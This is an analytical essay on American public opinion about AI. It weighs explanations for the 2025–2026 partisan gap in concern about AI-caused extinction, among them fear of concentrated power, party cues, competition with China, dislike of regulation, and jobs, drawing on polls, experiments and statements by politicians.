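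The experiment shows how people respond to a version of step 2, which is included in the pessimistic speech. In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The pessimistic speech also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answers.

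The remark about tycoons seems to have mattered less than the warning about jobs. Among Americans, the pessimistic speech raised support for constraints on big tech, such as stronger regulation or breaking up monopolies, by 3.0 points. The optimistic speech, with no mention of tycoons, raised it by 2.5 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so there is no sign that hearing about concentrated benefits increased support for these constraints.

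Battiston and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale and found no significant differences in the speeches' effects by political ideology. If people on the left are especially sensitive to concentrated wealth, the pessimistic speech should have affected them more. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference. If about a third of participants were on the left and a third on the right, the margin of error for the difference in effect between the two groups would be about ±6 points, almost as large as the speech's average effect.

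A comparison by values gives a similar result. The researchers used a psychological test to identify egalitarians, who object to large differences in wealth and status, and individualists, who want society to leave people alone. The test measures the two on separate scales, so a person can be both. The pessimistic speech raised egalitarians' willingness to sign a petition to protect workers from AI by 1.9 points and individualists' by 1.8 points, but both effects are small enough to be due to chance.

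The researchers did not report an effect on extinction concern, so the experiment provides little evidence about step 3. The closest outcome is participants' use of arguments against AI other than job losses, such as that AI is bad for humanity, that it creates security risks or that AI companies can't be trusted. The pessimistic speech had no detectable effect on the use of these arguments (p = 0.93). But participants could give only two arguments each, and after a speech about jobs, many probably used one of them to talk about jobs.

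One short speech is also a weak treatment. Its effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. If progressives associate AI with oligarchy, they presumably came to do so over years of news about Musk and other billionaires, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't reproduce. The survey ended just before Trump's election in November 2024, after which the parties moved apart on AI.

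### Has anyone measured all three in the same people?

No published study seems to directly measure ideology, worry about concentrated power and extinction concern in the same people and test whether worry about power explains any link between the other two. Three existing datasets contain at least a rough measure of each. The experiment with speeches has no measure of extinction concern.

| Source | Politics | Concentrated power | Extinction |
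|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Conservative to progressive | AI concentrating power; AI causing inequality | Superintelligence |
| YouGov | Party | Technology's effect on corporate power and inequality | "A technology" ending the human race |
| Moreira and colleagues | Party | Votes for preventing centralized power | Votes for preventing AI from destroying humanity |
| Battiston and colleagues | Left to right | Random assignment to a speech about "tech tycoons" | None reported |

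YouGov showed each of its 2,177 respondents a random 15 of 25 possible effects of technology, so about 760 people should have answered both the question about corporate power and the one about the end of the human race. With their individual answers, researchers could estimate *a* and *b* from the mediation formula. YouGov has published results for groups, such as parties and age groups, but these can't show whether the people worried about corporate power are the same people who worry about extinction.

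The party figures do allow a rough check of whether the hypothesis is numerically possible. Suppose that worry follows a bell curve in each party, and that everyone above a certain level of worry tells YouGov that they are concerned. The gap on inequality (70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans) then amounts to about 0.67 standard deviations, and the gap on the end of the human race (46% and 37%) to about 0.23. For worry about inequality to explain the whole gap in extinction concern, *b* would have to be

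$$\frac{0.23}{0.67} \approx 0.34$$

Worry about concentrated power quite plausibly explains progressives' concern, since the average correlation between concerns was higher in the Clearer Thinking study. The gap between progressives and conservatives is also larger for inequality than for extinction, as the hypothesis predicts.

But the same calculation would work for almost any issue that Democrats care about much more than Republicans. YouGov found the same partisan gap on discrimination (70% and 44%) as on inequality. The gap on the environment was larger, so environmental worry would explain all of the difference over extinction if *b* were only about 0.24.

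The Clearer Thinking data allow a different estimate. The correlation between conservatism and worry about concentrated power was probably no stronger than −0.15, or the researchers would have listed it. If *b* equals the average correlation of 0.48, the indirect effect is at most

$$-0.15 \times 0.48 \approx -0.07$$

In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about extinction, a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations. The two groups are roughly two standard deviations apart in ideology, so the total effect of ideology, *c*, is about −0.2. Worry about power would then explain at most about a third of the gap. Worry about inequality, with its correlation of −0.22, would explain at most about half.

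These shares could be too low. With only 403 participants, the true correlation for power could be as strong as −0.25, and progressives may have become more worried about AI and power after October 2025. But 0.48 is probably too high for *b*, because it partly reflects a general tendency to worry about AI.

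## What else could explain the gap?

At least four other things could explain the gap, even if nobody on the left feared concentrated power. People may take their opinions about AI from party leaders. Conservatives may care more about beating China, or they may play down the danger because they dislike regulation. Democrats may also be more likely to have the jobs that AI threatens most.

Each of these explanations has to account for both the gap and its recent appearance. In 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in general, and conservatives were about as worried as liberals about extinction. Because the gap appeared within three years, a disagreement that has divided left and right for decades can't explain it by itself.

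### Party cues

Few people have time to study AI, so many probably rely on party cues, signals from leaders about what to think. A leader's praise for something makes supporters like it more and opponents more suspicious of it. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that he was still playing down worries about AI in September 2026, arguing that the United States had to beat China. Axios suggests that his support for AI may be reassuring some Republicans.

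Party cues and the acceleration hypothesis lead to different predictions about what would happen if the next president were a Democrat who promoted the AI companies. If party cues explain the gap, Democrats should become calmer and Republicans more worried. If Democrats are worried because they fear concentrated power, they should stay worried for as long as a few companies control the technology.

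The timing of the reversal in Pew's surveys fits party cues, but it fits the acceleration hypothesis almost as well. Technology executives sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration, and Elon Musk then led a cost-cutting drive inside the government. People who already feared the power of billionaires had new reasons to fear it just as the party cues changed.

Opinions about individual companies separate the two explanations a little better. In the Axios Harris ranking, the partisan gap in reputation widened for Nvidia, Meta and X as well as OpenAI, but Anthropic had almost no gap. Party cues would produce this pattern because Anthropic had clashed with the administration, while fear of concentrated power would not obviously do so, since Anthropic is also a leading AI company. However, the clash was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some progressives may see Anthropic as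 having resisted the concentration of power.

Trump's cue also seems fairly weak. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, included one question about the president's AI policy and another about what respondents themselves wanted.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 73 points |
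| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% | 32 points |
| Personally put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

Democrats and Republicans disagreed strongly when the question named Trump, but what they wanted differed by only 7 points, which is within the margin of error of probably about ±8 points. Republicans who aren't sure whether they approve of Trump's AI policy are unlikely to have changed their own views to match it. Another 28% of Republicans thought Trump himself put safety first, so they may see no conflict between supporting him and worrying about AI.

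In a report on the midterm elections, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, which also suggests that most voters are not following a party's lead on AI. But a Democrat can dislike a technology because Trump promotes it, without knowing the Democratic position. Party cues could therefore mainly affect Trump's opponents, which would fit the finding that concern about extinction rose among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives.

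### What voters believed before Trump's return

Trump's second administration probably didn't create the whole partisan division, because there were signs of it while Joe Biden was president. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) found a division in a survey from November 2023. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect the economy, including whether it would replace workers or add to their skills.

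The researchers sorted people with latent class analysis, which assumes that each respondent belongs to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave. The method does not use party at this stage, so any link between the groups and politics is a finding rather than something the researchers built in.

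*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to enhance what workers can do, "substituters" expect it to replace them, "skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know. The groups differed in their policy views and in how they voted. Substituters were more likely than others to support heavy regulation of AI and taxes on automation, which are usually left-wing positions, but also restrictions on immigration, which are usually right-wing. So in 2023, fear of losing jobs to AI could still lead people in either political direction.

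In another analysis of the same survey, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues showed people scenarios in which either AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed employment and prices. Respondents generally preferred AI, especially Democrats. This hints that Democrats were warmer towards AI, which fits Pew's finding that they were the less worried party that year, though people can prefer AI to offshoring and still worry about AI.

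Partisans were already somewhat divided under Biden, probably in the opposite direction from today. Cues from party leaders could explain such a reversal. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions they found. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, adds that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether leaders changed anyone's mind. Magistro now has funding for a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

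### What Democrats write to their donors

Fundraising emails are a good record of the party cues that politicians send their most committed supporters. Campaigns constantly test these emails and keep the language that brings in money. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* analyzes about 280,000 emails that candidates have sent since 2017.

During Biden's presidency, only 4% to 5% of Democratic emails mentioned billionaires, barely more than the Republican share. The Democratic share quadrupled in the weeks after Trump's second inauguration, peaked above 20% and has stayed around 15% since. Almost all the mentions are hostile.

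AI is a much smaller subject. Only about 0.7% of Democratic emails in 2026 were substantively about it, although this was three times the share a year earlier. Republican emails about AI also increased, slightly later. So few emails are unlikely to have caused a large shift in Democratic opinion. Politicians also send cues in speeches, interviews and social media posts, but if AI were a major part of their message, it would presumably appear more often in their emails.

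The content of the emails supports the acceleration hypothesis more strongly. Free Systems found 73 Democratic emails about AI in 2026, and 63 of them presented it as a threat. The largest category, at 26%, was money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centers and their energy use came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs fourth, at 12%. The difference between 26% and 12% is only about ten emails, so one campaign that sent many emails could have changed the order.

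These emails suggest that party cues and fear of concentrated power may be partly the same explanation. Democratic leaders could be teaching their supporters that AI is a tool of the billionaires, and that could be why those supporters worry about it. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, the researchers Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier describe a similar contrast, with Republicans following the Trump administration in doubting any regulation of AI and Democrats emphasizing consumer protection and resisting corporate power.

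How often the emails mention AI also varies within the Democratic Party, and opposition to Trump doesn't easily explain why. The most left-wing members of Congress mention AI more than twice as often as members near the middle of the party, and more than ten times as often as centrists. In 2026, more than 7% of Senator Elizabeth Warren's emails mentioned it. Centrist Democrats oppose Trump too, so if Democrats brought up AI only to attack him, centrists should mention it more than they do. The pattern makes more sense if hostility to AI comes partly from left-wing views about wealth.

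But the emails are not evidence that worry about concentrated power leads to worry about extinction. Free Systems concludes that Democratic rhetoric is starting to present AI as the billionaires' latest project, not as a safety issue. Liberals who became more worried about human survival probably did not get that idea from Democratic fundraising emails.

The gap might change when the presidency changes parties. Free Systems suggests that whichever party is out of power tends to attack the technology industry. Attacks on technology companies in Republican emails peaked around 2021, under Biden, at almost the level of the Democrats' recent attacks on Musk. Most were about censorship on social media, and they faded over the next few years. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that voters won't believe an anti-AI message from a governing party that hosts technology executives and promotes data centers.

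This would explain why Republicans were more worried about AI under Biden and Democrats under Trump. But two presidencies are very few cases, and Republicans became much more worried about AI between 2021 and 2023, even as their party attacked technology companies less often. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably mattered more than party messages during those years.

### Competition with China

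A person can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose slowing down, because China might then build the same systems first. If this reasoning is more common on the right, conservatives and progressives should disagree more about what to do than about how dangerous AI is. The acceleration hypothesis, by contrast, requires them to disagree about the danger itself.

In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce this risk by slowing AI development if the US might then fall behind other countries. Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the American lead.

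Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives results by 2024 vote:

| Answer | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Development should continue because of the potential benefits | 28% | 40% | −12 |

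The first row is unusually useful because it measures how likely people think the catastrophe is, not just how much it concerns them. Trump voters saw less danger, and the 10-point gap is probably real, since its margin of error is about ±6 points if the poll included 700 voters on each side. But Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to be "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity (17% of all adults were), so the gap comes from people with more moderate fears.

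The gap between Harris and Trump voters was 14 points on support for a pause and 10 points on seeing at least a moderate danger. We would expect a wider gap on a pause if competition with China were part of the explanation, but the difference could easily be chance. The share of Harris voters who wanted a pause was 83% as large as the share who saw at least a moderate danger, compared with 73% among Trump voters. Trump voters seem a little less willing to act on their fears, and the race with China is a plausible reason.

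Other polls show that most Republicans prefer caution even when the question mentions the drawbacks of going slowly. Gallup found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Conservatives and Republicans were more likely than liberals and Democrats to choose speed, but most of them still chose caution. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

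Fear of China also doesn't seem to have divided the parties at first. In an earlier survey, America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support for limits fell when respondents considered that China might become the world leader, so the argument can change people's answers. But it would create a gap only if it persuaded conservatives much more than progressives.

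Republicans are also not especially likely to think that the United States is behind. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the United States leads the world in AI, while more people in both parties named China. If fear of losing the race made people play down the dangers, Democrats would have at least as much reason to do so, though Republicans may care more about winning.

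Competition with China helps explain why the parties disagree about the pace of AI, but it does not explain the gap in extinction concern well. It would explain that gap only if people who wanted to win the AI race also persuaded themselves that the race was safe.

### Dislike of regulation

People sometimes persuade themselves that a problem is small because they dislike the remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper about climate change and other issues. In one experiment, 22% of Republicans who were told that the remedy for climate change was government regulation accepted a scientific estimate of future warming, compared with 55% of those told it was the free market.

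The effect was not limited to conservatives. In another experiment, supporters of strict gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So the same bias could affect both sides of the debate about AI. A proposal for a new federal agency to address the risk might lead a conservative to doubt that AI is dangerous and a progressive to believe that it is.

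Solution aversion predicts that worry about AI depends more on the proposed remedy than on who owns the AI. If pollsters told respondents that private insurers or voluntary standards could make AI safe, conservatives' worry should rise towards progressives' level. The acceleration hypothesis predicts that the owner matters more, at least to progressives. Solution aversion should also be strongest among economic conservatives, who object most to regulation, and weaker among social conservatives.

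There is little direct evidence. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults in May 2024 about possible future AI systems that could feel and perceive. Of the respondents, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, and 59% agreed that these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. Right-leaning respondents reportedly wanted less regulation than others.

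That result fits solution aversion, but it would also fit two simpler explanations. Conservatives might see the same danger as progressives but still reject the remedy. Or they might see less danger for reasons unrelated to the remedy, and so feel less need for regulation. Only an experiment that randomly varies the remedy, like Campbell and Kay's, could distinguish between these three explanations. The question is also an indirect measure of concern about extinction, since people may want to regulate AI that can feel in order to protect the AI.

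A bigger problem is that Republican voters don't seem to dislike AI regulation strongly. Eichen and colleagues asked in April 2025 whether the government should strictly regulate AI. They expected a partisan divide because the parties disagree about regulating business in general, but they found none, and 58% of all adults agreed. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, reports a survey from early 2026 in which 53% of Republicans thought the government should do more to regulate AI. Opposition is more common among the party's business-friendly politicians (Tech Brew, 2025), but the polls survey the general public.

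The timing also doesn't fit dislike of regulation as the explanation. Republicans were no fonder of regulation in 2023, when they were the more worried party. Since then, they have become more confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, because Trump now runs it. If distrust of regulators had been holding down their worry, that worry should have increased under a president they trust, but it fell between 2023 and 2025. Dislike of regulation could have mattered more as regulation became a realistic prospect, but it can't be the main reason for the reversal.

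### Work and education

Democrats and Republicans tend to do different jobs, and AI affects some jobs much more than others. If Democrats worry more because more of them are accountants and programmers, ideology may explain little of the gap. In that case, a Democrat and a Republican with the same job and education should be equally worried. If the acceleration hypothesis is right, the Democrat should still worry more.

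Economists have made this comparison for AI use, but not for fear of AI. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers from 2024 and 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week. Over the whole period, the gap was 4.8 percentage points.

Education explains nearly all of this. Among these workers, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, while 23% and 30% had some college education. Bloom and Makridis estimated that having a degree raised the chance of frequent AI use by 16.2 points and having some college education by 5.3 points, compared with having neither. The differences in education should therefore produce a gap of

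$$16.2 \times (0.57 - 0.30) + 5.3 \times (0.23 - 0.30) \approx 4.0$$

percentage points. That leaves 0.8 points, which is what they found when they held education constant, and it could easily be chance. When they also compared people in the same kinds of occupation and industry, with similar personal characteristics, the gap reversed: Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use AI often.

The same arithmetic suggests that controlling for education would not shrink the gap in concern much. For education to explain the whole 7-point gap in Pew's June 2026 survey, college graduates would have to be roughly 26 points more worried than everyone else (7 divided by 0.27), which is a very large difference. Graduates also use AI more, and if familiarity makes people less worried, controlling for both education and AI use could even widen the partisan gap.

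Controlling for gender and age would probably shrink the gap a little more. In the Gallup data, 54% of Democratic workers and 40% of Republican workers were women. If women are a quarter of a standard deviation more concerned about AI than men, as the Clearer Thinking study suggests, that difference would create a partisan gap of about 1 or 2 points. Democratic workers were also almost four years younger on average, which might add about 2 points to the gap in extinction concern, judging by the difference between young and old respondents in YouGov's 2023 poll.

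Together, these rough estimates come to perhaps 3 or 4 points, compared with a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in September 2026. Democrats were already younger, more educated and more often women in 2023, when there was no gap in concern about extinction. The makeup of the parties changes too slowly to explain a 20-point swing in three years.

Work could still matter if AI had recently become more threatening to the jobs that Democrats do. Bloom and Makridis asked people how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their job within five years. Up to the end of 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans considered it at least somewhat likely. In a later version of the paper, they report a gap of 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026. They think beliefs may have begun to diverge faster than differences in people's jobs can explain.

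Worry about jobs seems to differ more by party than these estimates of risk do. ScienceBlog reports a survey in which 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. This 18-point gap is more than four times the gap in the Gallup data. The questions differ, since this survey included reduced hours and had no five-year limit. But the contrast suggests that Democrats may be more anxious even when they see only a slightly higher risk to themselves, which would point to politics rather than occupation as the explanation.

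At first sight, maps of the jobs most exposed to AI support the occupational explanation. For the Brookings Institution report *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) combined data on how people use Anthropic's Claude with the mix of occupations in each county. They gave tasks that Claude completed with little human input twice the weight of tasks where a person worked alongside it. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and these 62 had three-quarters of the group's population.

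But a county's vote doesn't show how its most exposed workers voted. Programmers in Manhattan could be more Republican than their neighbors. Muro and colleagues attribute the pattern to where people with certain skills work, and they do not claim that exposure makes anyone vote Democratic or become anxious. Arizona and Georgia are exceptions to the pattern, since Trump won both and they are among the 15 most exposed states.

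The differences in exposure are also modest. By this measure, 13% to 17% of work is exposed in the highly exposed Democratic-leaning states, compared with 10% to 11% in the least exposed states. If every exposed worker worried about AI and nobody else did, the gap between the most and least exposed states would be only about 7 points. Exposure could have a wider effect, since people can also worry about a spouse's job or the local economy. But the worry would have to spread far beyond the affected workers to explain a national gap of 17 points, and it would still be unclear why people who fear for their jobs would also fear extinction.

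Age is another possible explanation, but it can account for only a tiny part of the partisan gap in concern about AI and jobs. Younger workers lean left, and many are looking for the entry-level jobs that AI may replace. In the Axios Harris poll, 42% of the youngest adults (Generation Z) expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 39% of Generation X and 37% of baby boomers. The partisan gap on that question was 8 points.

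### Comparing the explanations

Party cues fit the timing of the reversal best, though their advantage over the acceleration hypothesis is small. They also explain why Republicans were warier than Democrats under Biden, which fear of concentrated power does not. The acceleration hypothesis better explains differences among Democrats. The two could easily work together if Trump's alliance with the industry made its power more visible and Democratic politicians told their supporters to resent it. In that case, a change of president would reduce the gap without removing it.

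In the table, "partly" means an explanation fits the observation only with an extra assumption, and a dash means the observation has little bearing on the explanation.

| Observation | Fear of concentrated power | Party cues | Competition with China | Dislike of regulation | Work and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans were more worried about AI in 2021 and 2023 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
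| The gap in general concern closed by June 2025 and reversed by June 2026 | Fits | Fits | Partly | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Extinction concern rose among liberals but not conservatives after 2023 | Partly | Partly | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| The partisan gap in reputation grew for OpenAI but is tiny for Anthropic | Partly | Fits | – | – | – |
| Left-wing Democrats write to donors about AI far more than centrists do | Fits | Partly | – | – | – |
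| The parties disagree about the pace of AI but agree on keeping it under human control | – | – | Fits | Doesn't fit | – |
| A gap in expected job loss appeared by early 2026 | – | Fits | – | – | Partly |

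## How divided are the right and the left among themselves?

Some of the Americans most alarmed about AI are conservatives, and some of the left's fiercest critics of technology billionaires think talk of extinction is marketing. These critics are a serious problem for the acceleration hypothesis, because they fear concentrated power but dismiss the danger of extinction. The alarmed conservatives are a smaller problem for it, since several of them also fear concentrated power. These examples come from politicians and writers, who are not a representative sample of voters, so they can't show how common each view is.

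### Conservatives who fear AI

In September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff from the Trump administration.

Miller began his talk with the risk of human extinction. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line, and nobody knows how to read its more than a trillion adjustable numbers or make sure that its goals match human ones. Miller put the chance that superintelligence would cause extinction at well over 50%. But he spent little of the talk on this risk, because he had found that many people think it is too speculative or too distant to worry about.

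His other four arguments assume that humanity survives. AI tutors would let the companies teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area. AI would learn any job faster than a person can, so it would take the new jobs as well as the old ones, and families would have to live on welfare funded by taxes on AI companies. Artificial partners would be so attentive that young people would lose interest in real ones. Developers who had abandoned traditional religion would build themselves a substitute god.

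Miller wanted every country to stop developing superintelligence. He expected the objection that China would then build it first, and answered that the United States and China are racing off a cliff, so neither would gain by winning. Once both understood this, neither would have a reason to cheat on a ban. This argument works only if both governments are convinced that they could not control superintelligence. A government that thought it had a 90% chance of keeping control might still cheat.

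Two of Miller's arguments are partly about concentrated power, since a few companies would shape children's beliefs and support everyone financially. But he objected to the companies' values more than to their wealth. He has said inequality might be a better argument to use with liberals.

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, comes closer to the left's complaint. He has called the leaders of the AI industry "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" (Salon, 2025). On September 15, 2026, he spoke right after Bernie Sanders at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that both men warned of catastrophe and attacked the power of Silicon Valley billionaires. Bannon said the AI companies wanted the public to carry all the risk,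 including future bailouts, while they kept the profits. Sanders called on Congress to act, but Bannon preferred that Trump use his executive powers.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, worries mainly about workers and communities. *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), a post on the blog Tony's Kansas City, quotes an essay in which he calls AI a tool that people can use for good or ill. He argues that the country can't leave that choice to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto". Someone could accept all of this without believing that AI might kill everyone.

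A fourth argument, *Making a conservative case for alignment*, hardly mentions the power of companies. AE Studio, which does alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), published it in November 2024. It presents preventing extinction as conservative in the most basic sense, because conservatives want to preserve what earlier generations built. It also argues that an American system nobody could control would threaten US sovereignty as much as a Chinese one.

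Unlike Miller, AE Studio doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It expects that some alignment techniques will make AI both safer and more useful, so a country could lead on both. If that is wrong, conservatives will have to choose between speed and safety. AE Studio also has an interest in the outcome, as it acknowledges, because it recommends government funding for the kind of unconventional research it does.

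AE Studio's staff had tried these arguments on Republican lawmakers and congressional aides, and found their listeners receptive once they understood how little developers know about what happens inside AI models. If that is typical, conservatives can come to fear extinction without first worrying about billionaires. In the mediation formula, that route would be part of the direct effect, *c′*.

### Conservatives who want AI to move faster

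Trump takes the opposite view. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Lowe Doescher's *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (2026), published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, defends him and portrays the Democrats as the party of Big Tech, accusing them of marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI companies, who had called for regulation and a slowdown.

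The technology investors around Trump want the government to remove obstacles to AI development. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has called developing AI a moral obligation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wants to cut red tape so that American companies win. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on a September 2026 program from the public broadcaster OPB that Sacks sees AI companies' warnings about the technology as "regulatory capture". Sacks means that companies such as Anthropic exaggerate the danger to promote their models and get rules that suit them.

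Some people around the president disagree with the investors. In *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026), a White House correspondent counts four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. Andreessen leads the one that wants faster development, and the other three are united against it. By September, the administration itself had split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

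Republicans in Congress are divided as well. After Trump called the danger a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson took a middle position. He thought Congress might need to set some limits but rejected a moratorium because "we will lose the race".

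The industry's clearest defeat among Republicans was over preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in opposing it. Some of these Republicans may have cared more about federalism than about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, opposed a later attempt, saying states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else".

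Both the AI industry and supporters of AI safeguards are spending money to win over Republicans. Leading the Future, a political action committee that defends the industry, had about $100 million in late 2025. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a much smaller campaign to build conservative support for safeguards.

### What the Institute for Family Studies found

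Republican voters seem closer to Hawley than to Andreessen, at least on child safety and regulation. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, published a survey of almost 6,200 people in January 2026. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) combined a national sample with larger samples from five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and from Michigan, a swing state.

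Toscano and Stone asked registered voters which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI. Of those voters, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". The two negative answers total 71%, far above the roughly 50% of adults who tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. Most of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Unlike Pew, Toscano and Stone offered no middle answer, and "concerning" is mild enough that many ambivalent people would choose it.

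The survey also included statements by five public figures, with the names removed so that voters would react to the arguments.

| Source of the statement | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must make moral judgment part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve lives by speeding up science | 38% |
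| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Hawley, a Republican, said that AI "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite", which is close to step 2 of the acceleration hypothesis. The question hid the names, which reduces the influence of party cues and makes it unusually useful for testing whether left and right see AI as concentrating power. But Toscano and Stone report agreement only for voters as a whole. The statement also combines several complaints, so a person could agree with it because of the elite, the threat to workers or the damage to American ideals.

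Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned people both strongly supported regulation in the survey. Republican-aligned people were those who had voted for Trump in 2024, or who had not voted but were conservative, and Democratic-aligned people were defined in the equivalent way. Among all voters, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI.

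The survey had no question about extinction. The closest was about a rogue AI system that shuts down a power plant, and 69% wanted major financial penalties for the company responsible. For a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% did. Voters in the Republican states tended to support penalties slightly more than the national average, especially for the suicide and for public catastrophes. These answers are weak evidence about how much conservatives fear losing control of AI, because people can want to punish a company for a disaster without thinking the disaster is likely.

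Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone chose the party and position at random so that they could compare the positions across similar groups of voters.

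Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. The other two positions divided the right:

- **Preemption.** Republican-aligned voters nationally were fairly neutral. In the 17 states where Trump did best, they strongly opposed Republican candidates who supported it, while in the most Democratic states they favored such candidates.
- **Power for data centers.** Democratic-aligned voters were strongly opposed, but Republican-aligned voters were mixed.

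The regional difference over preemption deserves some caution because the groups compared are small. Three positions, two candidate parties, two groups of voters and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with at most about 170 people in each on average. The combinations with Republicans from Democratic states probably had far fewer, because the survey concentrated on Republican states. Toscano and Stone also advise taking people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt".

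### Whose power does the right fear?

Some on the right distrust concentrated power, but they object to different things. Bannon and Hawley attack the wealth and influence of technology companies, much as Sanders does. Others object that the companies are liberal. Vice President JD Vance has warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers, according to Molloy (2026) in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*. Molloy complains that Vance seems to make an exception for Elon Musk, the one owner who has been caught doing this. A conservative with Vance's worry would find an AI company much less threatening if its owner shared their politics, however rich that owner was.

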